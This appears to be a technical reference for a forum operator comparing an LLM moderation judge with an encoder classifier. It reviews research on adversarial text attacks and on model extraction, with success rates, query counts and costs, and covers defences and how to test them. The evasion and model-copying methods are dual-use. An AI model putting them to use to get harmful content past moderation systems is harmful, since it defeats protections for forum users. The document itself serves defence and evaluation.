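No published study appears to have tested character changes, synonym substitution and universal triggers against both encoder classifiers and prompted LLM judges, so we don't know whether replacing a judge with an encoder makes these attacks easier, or by how much.

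The closest experiment is *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (2023), which ran eight attack programs, including DeepWordBug, TextFooler and BERT-ATTACK, against BERT and two sizes of Google's Gemma language model. The tasks included recognising propaganda and checking facts. But none of the programs was a trigger attack, and the Gemma models weren't LLM judges. According to *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (2024), which used the same test framework, the researchers had trained each Gemma model as a classifier for its task. These models learned their rules from training, as an encoder does, so the results can't show how a judge with a written rule would respond.

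Gidatkar and colleagues also attacked encoders and a generative model, Flan-T5. But Flan-T5 had only 250 million parameters, so it poorly represents the LLMs that operators now use as judges.

Another approach is to alter texts until they fool an encoder and then test them on an LLM. *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (2025) did this with four BERT and RoBERTa toxicity classifiers and Llama Guard 2. On a collection of hate speech, 8% to 15% of the altered texts also fooled Llama Guard 2, and the rate for toxic texts alone was 31% to 42%. On a collection of rude comments, the overall rate was 1.8% to 3.1%. Llama Guard 2 recognised only about 6.5% of the toxic comments in that collection before they were altered, so the low rate isn't evidence of robustness.

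Replaying texts this way also favours the second model, because the attacker never searched for changes that would work on it. The results still show that the two kinds of model share some weaknesses.

Becker and colleagues ran character changes, word changes and paraphrases against trained detectors, and word changes succeeded most often. They used GPT-5-mini to label the data but did not run the attacks on that model, so the study does not compare an LLM with the detectors under attack.

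Becker and colleagues also found that the choice of texts can distort success rates. The original study had picked its 120 test texts using a lower threshold for one detector than it used to score the attacks, so that detector already classified 5% of the texts as harmless before anyone changed them. With newly chosen texts, success rates were about six percentage points lower on average. Inconsistent thresholds could easily produce a false difference of that size in a comparison of two designs.

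Phishing studies have tested LLM judges and classifiers separately. *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025) tested three LLM judges on rewritten versions of 189 phishing emails. The rewriting succeeded 0% of the time against Grok-3, 4.2% against GPT-4o and 12.7% against Claude Sonnet 4. *Adversarial Robustness of Phishing Email Detection* (2026) tested DistilBERT and a simple word-frequency classifier on a shared set of manipulated emails, but didn't test an LLM judge. The two studies used different emails and changed them in different ways, so comparing their results wouldn't show which design is harder to mislead.

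Tests of LLMs alone give some idea of how they might compare with encoders. *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* (2025) reports that LLMs are surprisingly robust to changes such as shuffled letters and invisible characters inserted between the visible ones. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026), synonym substitutions reduced the reliability of an LLM grading students' answers more than typing errors did. Some of the changed grades may have been right, because the substitutions sometimes altered the meaning or broke the grammar. An LLM judge may therefore have a larger advantage over an encoder on misspelled comments than on reworded ones, but this is only a guess because neither study tested an encoder for comparison.

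One reason for the gap is that some researchers deliberately left out LLMs. *Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (2025), a benchmark of defences for BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, excluded generative models because Llama 3 8B and Phi-3 were less accurate on unaltered texts, and its researchers argued that robustness matters only in an accurate model. Excluding those small models was reasonable, but GPT-5-mini has since matched the best trained classifier on hate speech, and the GovTech judges were far more accurate than the downloaded encoders.

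## Making a classifier harder to mislead

Most of the attack success rates so far come from classifiers that nobody had tried to protect. The forum's operator could clean up each comment before classifying it, train the classifier on attacked comments, or run it on many altered copies of each comment and take a vote.

### Cleaning up characters and spelling

Unicode defines a conversion called NFKC that turns many decorative letters into ordinary ones. It leaves a Cyrillic letter that looks like "a" unchanged because it belongs to a different alphabet, so the operator also needs a table of lookalikes. Applying the table everywhere would garble Russian comments. The software could apply it only to words that mix alphabets, but would then miss a word written entirely in lookalikes.

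Deleting hidden control characters isn't always enough. If an attacker used direction controls to scramble the stored order of the letters, the letters stay scrambled after the controls are gone. Deleting a backspace leaves the character it was hiding. The operator can avoid both problems by publishing the cleaned-up comment instead of the original, so readers see the same text as the classifier.

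Misspellings need a different defence. Pruthi and colleagues trained a small network to recognise each word before it is passed to BERT. The network receives the first letter, the last letter and the letters between them in no order, so "beuatiful" and "beautiful" produce the same input. It uses the surrounding words to choose from a vocabulary of 10,000. When it doesn't recognise a word, it can leave the word unchanged, pass it to a second recogniser with a larger vocabulary, or replace it with a neutral word such as "a".

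| Protection for BERT | Accuracy, no edits | One edit | Two edits | Recogniser's word errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% | |
| Training on attacked reviews | 89.6% | 47.0% | 20.2% | |
| Ordinary spellchecker | 89.0% | 67.0% | 55.0% | 11.2% |
| Recogniser, unknown words left alone | 89.8% | 68.0% | 58.5% | 10.2% |
| Recogniser with a second recogniser | 89.3% | 73.0% | 67.5% | 6.9% |
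| Recogniser with a neutral word | 88.3% | 75.0% | 68.0% | 10.6% |

The second recogniser made fewer mistakes, but the neutral word protected the classifier better because it left an attacker fewer different inputs to try. For every 100 misspellings of a word, BERT received about 30 different inputs when the recogniser left unknown words alone, 15 with the second recogniser and 11 with the neutral word.

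The attack tried every permitted single edit against the recogniser and BERT together, so the 75.0% figure is sound for those edits. But the recogniser relies on the first and last letters of each word, which the attack never changed and a forum user can.

Correction also damages some normal text. When the researchers used the neutral word in a task of judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, accuracy without an attack fell from 89.0% to 84.0%, because the recogniser changed correctly spelled names. They tested only English. A vocabulary built on film reviews would often lack slang, usernames, words from other languages and newly invented insults. Replacing such an insult with "a" would hide it from the classifier but leave it in the published comment. A forum would need to train the recogniser on its own comments and leave unknown words unchanged, which would reduce protection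 somewhat.

### Using the clean-up as evidence

A classifier can use the difference between the original and cleaned-up text instead of discarding it. *Modeling the Attack* describes a detector of AI-written text that converts each text to a standard form and measures how much it changed. The measurements include the number of character edits, the overlap in vocabulary and the similarity between the two versions' vectors. The detector then passes these measurements and the original text to ModernBERT.

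The next table compares this detector with a ModernBERT detector trained on attacked texts. It gives detection rates at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

| Change to the AI-written text | Trained on attacked texts | With measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Lookalike characters | 43.5% | 92.1% |
| Mixed character changes | 59.3% | 91.2% |
| Mixed word changes | 53.3% | 88.7% |
| Paraphrase | 51.2% | 85.4% |
| Mixed sentence changes | 48.8% | 82.6% |

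The gains are large, but the false-alarm rate is uncertain because the researchers kept only a tenth of the dataset's 1,087 human-written texts for testing. With about 109 texts, a single false alarm changes the rate by about one percentage point.

The training data may also have made the task easier. The comparison detector learned from attacked AI-written texts but no attacked human ones. If the new detector learned from the same texts, it could treat any sign of editing as a sign of AI. This would help explain why it improved on paraphrases, since they are usually fluent and correctly spelled and cleaning them up should change little. On the forum, many harmless users misspell words, and a classifier trained this way could flag their comments. To prevent this, the operator would have to include altered harmless comments in the training data.

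The researchers didn't test an attacker who queries the detector and tries to keep the measurements small. They list this as future work.

### Training on attacked examples

Adversarial training teaches the classifier to give the right label even when an attacker has changed the text. Its usual objective is

minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(X + δ; θ), y) ]

Here θ is the classifier's parameters, X is the embeddings of the words in text x, y is the correct label and L is the loss. δ is a change to the embeddings, and ε limits its size. Training searches for the most damaging change (the inner maximum) and adjusts the classifier to label the text correctly despite it (the outer minimum).

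Training programs approximate the inner maximum with a few steps along the gradient. Suppose an embedding has two numbers and the gradient of the loss is (3, 4). A step of length 0.1 in that direction gives δ = (0.06, 0.08). If ε is 0.05, the program shrinks δ to (0.03, 0.04). After the last step, it computes the loss with the changed embedding and the original label, then updates θ.

Changing embeddings directly during training is much faster than searching for real words, but the changed embedding usually doesn't correspond to any word. The classifier may therefore learn to resist changes that no attacker can make. The alternative is to run an attack program on the training texts and add the altered texts to the training set with their original labels.

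Bao, Wang and Zhao (2021) point out in *Defending Pre-trained Language Models from Adversarial Word Substitution Without Performance Sacrifice* that a fixed collection of attacked texts soon becomes outdated. The attacker can run the search again on the retrained classifier and find new words that work. In their tests on short film reviews, adversarial training raised BERT's accuracy under attack by TextFooler from 16.9% to only 34.6%. Pruthi and colleagues likewise found that their retrained models did not generalise to misspellings of new words.

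In *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Defending Word Substitution-based Attacks*, Meng, Dong and colleagues (2021) generated new attacked texts throughout training so that their collection would not become outdated. They generated these texts with one program, Geometry Attack, and then tested the classifier against it and three others.

| Attack | Success on news, before → after training | Success on long film reviews, before → after |
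|---|---|---|
| Geometry Attack (used in training) | 86.2% → 20.7% | 98.7% → 51.4% |
| TextFooler | 87.6% → 25.1% | 99.0% → 75.3% |
| PWWS | 63.6% → 26.1% | 99.2% → 79.1% |
| BAE | 17.9% → 10.7% | 54.0% → 35.1% |

On news stories, most of the protection carried over to TextFooler. On film reviews, the success rate fell by 47 percentage points for the attack used in training, but by only 24 for TextFooler and 20 for PWWS. The reviews averaged 292 words and the news stories 44, so reviews gave an attacker many more combinations to try. Meng and colleagues suggest that examples from one program may not match those from another. A classifier can learn to handle the words one program tends to insert without learning to handle another's.

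All four programs replace words, so this is a fairly easy test of whether protection carries over to other attacks. The result is no reason to expect protection against misspellings or universal triggers. The operator should train the classifier on several kinds of attack and reserve at least one other kind for testing.

Bao and colleagues added a second output to BERT that estimates whether someone has attacked the text. When it detects an attack, the software replaces rare words and some others with common synonyms and classifies the text again. Accuracy under TextFooler attacks rose to 66.0%, and accuracy on normal reviews stayed at about 86%. But Bao and colleagues name TextFooler as an example of a program that can supply the detector's training data, so the result may be weak evidence of how well the method handles unfamiliar attacks.

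### Proving that no allowed change works

An attack may exist even if an attack program fails to find one. Certified robustness replaces the search with a mathematical guarantee covering every text in a defined set. Checking the texts one by one is impossible, because even a few synonyms per word produce an enormous number of combinations. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) reports a median of 10³¹ combinations for long film reviews.

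Treating all synonyms as the same word would be simpler, but it destroys too much information. When Jia and colleagues linked each word to its neighbours, and those words to their own neighbours, 19,122 of 50,000 words ended up in one group that included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

They used interval bounds instead. Suppose an attacker may replace "good" with "fine" or "decent", and the three words have the embeddings (0.6, 0.3), (0.4, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.1). The first number always lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and the second between 0.1 and 0.3. If the classifier's score is twice the first number minus the second, it can't fall below 2 × 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.5. If any score above zero means "positive", the classifier will answer "positive" whichever of the three words the attacker uses.

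The bound is lower than 0.6, the lowest score any of the three words actually produces, because it also covers combinations that aren't words. A real network repeats the calculation at each layer, and this gap can grow each time. Jia and colleagues therefore trained their classifiers to keep the bounds tight as well as to label the original texts correctly.

For their best film-review classifier, the method guaranteed a correct answer on 74.2% of reviews, whichever allowed synonyms the attacker chose. A genetic search for attacks left accuracy at 75.0%, so the guarantee could not have been much higher. Under the same search, a classifier trained in the ordinary way was only 7.9% accurate. Certifying 1,000 reviews took five seconds, while attacking them took over three hours. However, the method lowered accuracy on normal reviews from 89% to 81% and made training take two to four times as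 long.

That classifier was a small convolutional network. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that the bounds grow exponentially with the number of layers and become too loose to use on BERT.

### Guarantees from a majority vote

Randomized smoothing works with BERT because it needs only the classifier's outputs. Ye, Gong and Liu (2020), in *SAFER*, make many copies of a text, replace words in each copy at random, and let the classifier vote. For a text X, let g(X, c) be the share of copies that receive label c. The guarantee holds if

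g(X, winner) − g(X, runner-up) − 2q > 0

where q is the largest share of votes that the attacker's synonyms can change.

The value of q depends on the lists the software draws its random replacements from. Suppose each list has 100 words, and replacing a word with an allowed synonym changes at most 5 of them. Changing one word can then affect at most 5% of the votes. If n words have allowed synonyms, q = 1 − 0.95ⁿ.

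Now suppose that 700 of 1,000 copies of a hostile review receive the label "negative" and 300 receive "positive".

| Replaceable words | Votes that can change | Lowest possible negative share | Highest possible positive share | Guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.8% | 60.2% | 39.8% | Yes |
| 4 | 18.5% | 51.5% | 48.5% | Yes |
| 5 | 22.6% | 47.4% | 52.6% | No |

The vote shares are estimates from a sample, so the software has to allow for sampling error. The guarantee then holds with a chosen level of confidence, such as 99%. A narrow win like the one in the second row would need more copies.

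Long reviews have far more than four replaceable words, but their lists often overlap completely. If a group of linked synonyms has no more than 100 members, SAFER gives every word in the group the same list, so swapping one for another changes no votes. Raising this limit makes complete overlap more common but also adds less closely related words to the lists. When Ye and colleagues raised it from 100 words to 1,000, a convolutional network's accuracy on normal film reviews fell from 88.1% to 67.5%.

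With BERT, SAFER guaranteed correct answers on 87.35% of long film reviews. But the rate varies greatly with the task. With a convolutional network, it was 81.2% on film reviews but only 24.9% on Amazon reviews.

*Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]* (Zeng, Xu and colleagues, 2023) presents RanMASK, which hides words instead of replacing them and so needs no synonym list. If each copy of a 40-word story shows the classifier only four words, and an attacker has changed two words in the story, about 81% of the copies contain neither changed word, so the attack can change at most about 19% of the votes. Zeng and colleagues certified more than half of a set of news stories against any change to five words, and more than half of a set of short film reviews against any change to two.

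Hiding more words lowers accuracy. According to *MaskPure* (2024), RanMASK was 96.2% accurate on news when it hid 40% of the words, but for a typical story it could guarantee the result against only one changed word. Hiding 90% raised the guarantee to five words and lowered accuracy to 91.1%.

### What a certificate covers

A certificate from SAFER means that no combination of synonyms from its list will change the verdict on that particular text. It doesn't cover unlisted synonyms, misspellings, added sentences or paraphrases. For example, "The actors deserved a livelier story" expresses much the same opinion as "A dull script wastes a gifted cast", but swapping listed synonyms can't turn one into the other, so a certificate for the second sentence doesn't cover the first.

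Later methods cover larger sets of changes. *CERT-ED* (2024) includes insertions and deletions as well as substitutions, and *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) aims to cover every text within a set number of character edits. A full paraphrase requires more than a small number of edits.

Expanding the set of changes a certificate covers can also force the classifier to mislabel text. "You are a star and everybody wants you here" differs from the abusive comment at the start of this reference by only three words. If a classifier is certified to label the friendly comment acceptable even after any three words change, it must also label the abusive one acceptable. The certificate would still be valid, even though that label is wrong. Allowing only swaps from a synonym list avoids most such cases but leaves more attacks outside the guarantee.

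A certificate also does not show whether the original verdict was right. The percentages above count only test texts that the classifier labelled correctly. When the forum receives a new comment, a verdict certified as stable may still be wrong.

### Defences under the same attacks

*Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021) is an early comparison of defences for BERT. It limited how many words an attack could change and how many queries it could send, and the defences couldn't use the attacker's synonym list. Each cell gives accuracy on normal texts, then accuracy under attack by TextFooler.

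| Protection for BERT | News | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5% / 19.1% | 92.1% / 10.3% |
| Attacked texts added to training | 94.4% / 38.6% | 91.9% / 19.0% |
| FreeLB (changes to embeddings) | 94.7% / 31.6% | 93.0% / 29.4% |
| FreeLB++ (larger changes) | 95.1% / 51.5% | 93.2% / 45.3% |
| SAFER | 94.3% / 31.8% | 91.5% / 39.5% |
| RanMASK | 91.7% / 37.9% | 92.3% / 22.0% |

FreeLB++, which removes the limit ε and takes more steps, did best without reducing normal accuracy. Even so, TextFooler misled it on about half the texts.

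SAFER's accuracy under attack on film reviews was 39.5%, far below the 87.35% that Ye and colleagues certified. The guarantee didn't apply because the attacker used synonyms outside SAFER's list. Giving SAFER the attacker's list raised its accuracy on news from 31.8% to 46.6%, but real attackers don't share their lists.

The researchers had also averaged the copies' scores instead of counting votes. With votes, SAFER's accuracy on news rose to 78.6%. Li and colleagues attribute much of this increase to the attack program, TextFooler, which looks for small drops in the score. A near-unanimous vote often doesn't change when one word does. An attacker who can work from labels alone might do better. *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications* (2023) reached a similar conclusion about random masking. The defense worked best with a single random copy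 and became more vulnerable as the number of copies grew, which suggests that the randomness had mostly obstructed the search.

*Tougher Text, Smarter Models* compared newer defences on BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa. Label smoothing trains the classifier toward a less certain target, such as 0.9 instead of 1. During training, temperature scaling divides the classifier's scores by a number, here 10, before softmax. The cells show accuracy on short film reviews with no attack, under TextFooler and under TextBugger. Training time is for RoBERTa, relative to ordinary training.

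| Protection | BERT | RoBERTa | DeBERTa | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5 / 6.6 / 28.1% | 93.8 / 7.8 / 31.5% | 95.2 / 8.6 / 39.7% | 1 |
| PGD (changes to embeddings) | 92.6 / 8.7 / 34.3% | 94.3 / 8.8 / 34.2% | 94.7 / 8.7 / 38.9% | 6.3 |
| FreeLB | 92.0 / 8.6 / 31.8% | 95.1 / 6.4 / 36.9% | 95.2 / 10.3 / 44.1% | 2.6 |
| Adversarial label smoothing | 91.2 / 15.5 / 39.4% | 94.5 / 23.5 / 52.5% | 95.6 / 15.8 / 52.2% | 1.2 |
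| Temperature scaling | 91.7 / 41.6 / 50.9% | 94.7 / 45.6 / 56.8% | 95.7 / 55.0 / 65.8% | 1.1 |
| Temperature scaling with entropy | 91.8 / 43.3 / 53.3% | 94.8 / 48.9 / 59.9% | 95.6 / 56.1 / 66.2% | 1.1 |

Choosing a newer encoder barely helped against TextFooler. Without a defense, accuracy under attack fell below 9% for all three models and for BGE-M3, a larger encoder from 2024. PGD and FreeLB added little protection in this benchmark, despite the extra computation they need for training. The benchmark didn't include FreeLB++, so it doesn't contradict the best result from 2021.

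Part of the benefit of temperature scaling may come from hiding the scores. Training divides the scores by 10, so the classifier needs a gap of about 30 between them, instead of 3, to give a label a probability of 0.95. If the deployed classifier doesn't divide by 10, a gap of 30 gives a probability so close to 1 that computer arithmetic rounds it to 1. TextFooler then can't detect which words matter, even if the right substitution would still change the label. According to the benchmark, badly calibrated models can create an "illusion of robustness" in this way. Before relying on the method, an operator should rescale the scores and attack the classifier again.

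The benchmark introduces the entropy version, which raises the temperature when the classifier is uncertain. With two labels and the published settings, the temperature can only range from 10 to about 10.35, so it's unclear why this should add several percentage points. Both attack programs date from before 2021 because the software library the researchers used had no newer ones.

### Whether an LLM judge is harder to protect

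An encoder classifier is more practical to harden because the operator has its weights, can retrain it whenever a new attack appears, and can run it many times per comment. At Roitman's typical speeds, voting on 100 copies one after another would take 1 to 7 seconds with a specialised model and 50 to 500 seconds with an LLM. Running the copies in parallel would shorten the wait but not reduce the computation. The operator of a commercial judge usually can't change its weights and would pay for every copy.

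Smoothing needs a fixed set of labels to count, not an encoder, so it can also work with an LLM judge that answers "yes" or "no". *Certified Robustness for Large Language Models with Self-Denoising* (2023) used the LLM Alpaca to fill in the hidden words before classification. The researchers used 500 copies to estimate each vote and certified only 100 test texts per dataset. *CluCERT* (2025) also applies smoothing to LLMs, replacing words with others of similar meaning.

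These certificates cover only limited changes to words, so they don't protect an LLM judge from instruction attacks, which can add whole sentences. Spelling correction, adversarial training and certificates address more of an encoder's weaknesses than of an LLM judge's.

That makes a classifier easier to improve, but it may not become more robust than the LLM judge. An LLM that handles misspellings well may need less protection against them than BERT does. Neither benchmark tested its defences on LLM judges, so there are no figures comparing a hardened encoder with a hardened judge under the same attacks.

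## Testing a replacement and deciding what to deploy

Published attack success rates can't tell the forum's operator which design to choose, because they come from other texts, models and attackers. The operator needs to test the current judge and the proposed classifier on the same comments, in this order:

1. Decide what the attacker can see and how many attempts they get.
2. Collect test comments from sources that were not used in training, and set both systems to the same false-alarm rate.
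3. Send unchanged comments again to measure the noise floor.
4. Apply changes that leave the correct label the same.
5. Let an attacker adapt within a query budget.
6. Report the results with intervals.

### What the attacker can see

Li and colleagues distinguish three levels of attacker knowledge. At the lowest level, the attacker sees only what the system does with a text. At the next, the attacker also knows the judge's questions. At the highest, the attacker buys access to the same model and searches for attacks offline. If the encoder is public, attackers also have its weights.

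A private classifier can become nearly as exposed as a public one, because an attacker can copy it. The attacker sends it texts, records the verdicts and fine-tunes another BERT model on them. Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (*Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, 2019) copied a film-review sentiment classifier this way without using any film reviews.

| Model | Queries | Accuracy |
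|---|---|---|
| Original | | 93.1% |
| Copy from Wikipedia text, using probabilities | 67,349 | 91.4% |
| Copy from Wikipedia text, using labels only | 67,349 | 91.3% |
| Copy from random words, using probabilities | 67,349 | 90.1% |
| Copy from Wikipedia text, using probabilities | About 6,700 | 89.6% |

The estimated cost of the full set of queries was $62.35, so the smallest set would cost about $6. Hiding the probabilities made almost no difference to the copy's accuracy.

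An attacker who copies a classifier can use the copy's gradients, and misspellings that cause errors in the copy often cause errors in the original too. *Model Extraction and Adversarial Transferability, Your BERT is Vulnerable!* (He, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) copied four BERT classifiers and used each copy's gradients to choose which words to misspell. The originals misclassified 35.5% to 64.9% of the resulting texts. The misspellings may not have caused all of these errors, since the originals also misclassified 3% to 15% of ordinary test texts. The cheapest copy took 7,098 queries and cost an estimated $7.10.

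Secrecy still helps somewhat. On news stories, 47.5% of the altered texts fooled the original when both models were base BERT, but only 37.2% did when the attacker's copy was BERT-Large. Returning only labels lowered the attack's success rates on the four tasks to between 21.6% and 51.4%. Adding heavy noise to the probabilities lowered them further, but it also reduced one classifier's accuracy from 97.1% to 62.2%.

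Neither team copied an LLM judge, but an attacker should be able to do so by training an encoder on the judge's verdicts, just as an operator might to build the replacement. It's less clear how often attacks developed on a small copy would work on a much larger judge.

Attackers can also make repeated attempts more quickly and cheaply when the model is fast and cheap to run. Li and colleagues' adaptive search against Jev cost about $0.05 for 50 requests. At Roitman's typical delays, 1,000 queries in a row take 10 to 70 seconds with a specialised model and 8 to 83 minutes with an LLM. On the forum, posting limits matter more than the model's speed. If each account can post 20 comments a day, 7,098 queries would take almost a year with one account and about a week with 50. Once attackers have a copy, they can search on it without posting, so posting limits restrict only their final attempts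 on the forum.

The operator should attack the classifier twice, once with access to its weights and once through the comment box under the normal posting limits. A test that uses only the comment box can make the classifier look safer than it is. To check for this, the operator can train a copy on several thousand of the classifier's decisions, develop attacks on the copy, and try them on the original. If they work much more often than the attacks developed through the comment box, the comment-box test was too weak.

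### Comments from new sources

A classifier can score well by recognising where a text came from. Suppose the operator takes abusive training comments from user reports and harmless ones from a gardening board. The classifier may learn to treat any mention of plants as a sign of a harmless comment. This shortcut would raise its score on a test set drawn from the same two sources.

One way to measure the problem uses AUC (also called AUROC), which here is the share of harmful-harmless pairs in which the detector scores the harmful text higher. For example, if three abusive comments score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and three harmless ones score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, the abusive comment scores higher in every pair except 0.4 and 0.6. That is eight of the nine pairs, so the AUC is about 0.89.

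In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained linear probes on an LLM's internal activations to detect attacks and harmful requests, using about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. The probes' AUC was 0.996 when every dataset was split between training and testing, but 0.912 when one whole dataset at a time was held out for testing. The first method therefore overstated the AUC on unseen datasets by 8.4 points. On those datasets, the probes had an 8.8% chance of ranking a benign prompt above an attack or harmful request, not 0.4%.

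For probes on three other LLMs, the inflation was 8.0 to 16.5 points. The probes could take a shortcut by recognising a prompt's dataset, because six datasets contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones. Another classifier could identify the dataset from the same activations 89% of the time. Seven standard techniques for improving generalisation did not eliminate the inflation.

These probes aren't encoder classifiers, so the operator shouldn't subtract 8.4 points from an encoder's AUC. But the operator can easily adapt the test by leaving out an entire board or month of comments, training on the rest and testing on what was left out. A much lower score than on an ordinary random split is a sign that the classifier relies on a shortcut. Fomin notes that this test doesn't measure robustness to attackers, so the later steps are still necessary.

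### Equal false alarms

A detector that flags every comment has an attack success rate of 0%, so attack success rates are comparable only between systems with similar false-alarm rates. At their default settings, two DeBERTa detectors in Fomin's tests wrongly flagged 4.2% and 82.4% of harmless prompts.

It's usually easier to adjust the classifier to match the judge, because a judge that answers only "yes" or "no" has no threshold to adjust. Changing its prompt moves it unpredictably. Fomin tried four prompts with the same small Llama model:

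| Prompt | Hidden instructions detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Basic question | 11.0% | 1.4% |
| Names the type of attack | 23.5% | 0.5% |
| Includes three examples | 46.0% | 3.5% |
| Tells the model to act as a security analyst | 93.0% | 18.9% |

If the judge flags 27 of 900 harmless comments, or 3%, the operator sets the threshold so that the classifier also flags 27. The operator then needs to measure both rates again on different harmless comments. If the rates no longer match, the threshold fitted only the first set. Tied scores can also prevent a threshold from producing the target rate, as they did with Prompt Guard 2.

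The operator should also add each attack to harmless comments. If the false-alarm rate jumps, the system may be reacting to the added words themselves, and its low attack success rate doesn't reflect the harmless comments it wrongly flags.

### The noise floor

Li and colleagues measured noise by sending 200 unchanged texts twice more and comparing each decision with the first. They compared decisions because small changes in a score often have no effect. Jev's raw severity score changed in 75% of repeats on input moderation, but its decision changed in only 1%.

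For the forum, the most useful figure is the share of initially flagged abusive comments that pass when the operator sends them again unchanged. If 5% pass unchanged and 6% pass with an attack, the attack has added about one percentage point. Without this control, an edit that has no effect, such as an extra space at the end, can appear to work.

An encoder should normally give the same verdict every time it receives the same input. If it doesn't, the operator should look for a software update, a random defence such as smoothing, or rounding differences between machines.

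Noise also helps attackers. If a flagged comment has a 5% chance of passing on each independent attempt, posting it ten times gives it a 40% chance of passing at least once. In practice, verdicts probably change mostly on borderline comments. Reusing the first verdict for identical comments prevents attackers from benefiting by reposting, although they can respond by making small edits.

### Changes and adaptive attacks

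The operator next applies character changes, synonyms, triggers, commands and misleading arguments to comments that each system originally judged correctly. For each kind of attack the classifier was hardened against, the test also needs a variant that the hardening didn't cover. People who don't know the original labels should then label the altered comments, because some edits make an abusive comment no longer abusive.

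Suppose an attack gets 20 of 80 flagged comments through, but readers decide that 6 of the 20 are no longer abusive. The attack success rate is then 14 out of 80, or 17.5%, instead of 25%. A large difference between the two rates shows that some of the attack's edits change the correct label. The operator should report both rates, since the readers can be wrong too.

An attack that appears to fail also needs checking. Li and colleagues buried harmful requests in long harmless text and found almost no effect. They had planned to compare requests near Jev's decision boundary with requests far from it, but later discovered that their "near" group was farther away, so they treat the result as inconclusive. Recording scores as well as verdicts helps expose such problems and can reveal effects too small to change a verdict. In Li and colleagues' routing test, no system chose the attacker's action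 more than 1% of the time, but the probability Jev assigned to that action rose by 0.064, more than four times the largest rise for any LLM judge.

Fixed attacks measure only how well a system handles known tricks, so the operator needs adaptive attacks too. The query budget for attacks through the comment box should reflect the forum's posting limits, and the budget for attacks on a copy of the system should be much larger. It's best to report the attack success rate after 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 queries. If the rate is still rising at 1,000, the budget was too small to show how well the system resists a patient attacker.

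Testers must also run the attack against the whole system the operator will deploy, including spelling correction, thresholds and any second model. Testing the classifier alone and then adding the defences can make those defences look much stronger than they are.

The same number of queries may take attackers more time or money on one system than on the other, so the operator can run one comparison with equal queries and another with equal time. The search should also suit each target, unlike Li and colleagues' list of phrases, which favoured Jev.

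### Intervals for small tests

Few operators will have thousands of carefully labelled attacks, so chance can easily distort the results. The usual 95% interval for a measured rate p from n comments is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

If none of 80 attacks succeeds, p is 0 and the interval runs from 0% to 0%, which would wrongly imply that the attack never works. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) found that such intervals are too narrow for small tests. In simulations with 100 questions, 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time.

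They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also recommends Wilson for yes-or-no results. With z = 1.96, the Wilson interval is

[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

| Result | Usual interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 80 attacks succeed | 0% to 0% | 0% to 4.6% |
| 20 of 80 attacks succeed | 15.5% to 34.5% | 16.8% to 35.5% |
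| 1 of 100 harmless comments flagged | −1.0% to 3.0% | 0.2% to 5.4% |

Li and colleagues' bootstrap intervals have the same problem when no attack succeeded. They resampled the 79 harmful requests that Jev had flagged, so every resample also contained no successes and the interval was 0% to 0%. Zero successes in 79 requests is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4.6%.

These formulas assume independent results. Fifty variants of the same insult are likely to pass or fail together, so they don't count as fifty independent results. The operator can detect this problem by checking whether a few original comments account for most of the successes. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian methods that model such groups. If the operator tries many attacks and reports only the most successful, part of that attack's success may be luck, so the attack needs a second test on new comments.

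### The pass rate

The operator mainly wants to know how much abuse gets through. If attackers alter every comment that the system would otherwise catch, the answer is

pass rate = (1 − detection rate) + detection rate × attack success rate

Suppose two candidates have the same false-alarm rate.

| | Detection rate | Attack success rate | Missed without an attack | Lost to attacks | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
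| Detector A | 0.90 | 0.10 | 10% | 9% | 19% |
| Detector B | 0.64 | 0.02 | 36% | 1.3% | 37% |

Detector B is much harder to attack, but it lets through nearly twice as much abuse. Even if no attack on it succeeded, its pass rate would still be 36%. Detector A would remain the better choice unless its attack success rate rose above about 30%.

With 100 attacked comments per detector, the Wilson intervals are about 13% to 28% for A and 28% to 47% for B, so a test of this size can barely separate them. It couldn't separate detectors with pass rates of 19% and 24%.

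The formula assumes that every abusive user tries to evade the system. If only 10% do, the second term shrinks to a tenth, the pass rates become 10.9% and 36.1%, and ordinary detection matters even more. The operator should calculate both cases, because many more people can quickly start using an attack once it is published.

An operator who looks only at accuracy under attack can miss a loss of robustness. *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* gives an example from classifiers of gender bias. First training BERT-Large on related data raised its accuracy from 74.3% to 78.7%, but it also raised the average attack success rate from 48.5% to 51.3%. Accuracy under attack was 38.3% in both cases.

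### Keeping, replacing or combining

Suppose the tests show that under attack the forum's judge lets through 28% of abusive comments and the classifier lets through 19%. The judge's false-alarm rate is 4% and the classifier's is 5%. The operator could deploy one of them, or run both and flag a comment if either system does, or only if both do.

If the two models' errors are independent, flagging a comment when either model flags it misses 0.19 × 0.28 = 5.3% of abusive comments and raises the false-alarm rate to 1 − 0.95 × 0.96 = 8.8%. Flagging only when both models agree reduces the false-alarm rate to 0.05 × 0.04 = 0.2% but misses 1 − 0.81 × 0.72 = 41.7% of abusive comments.

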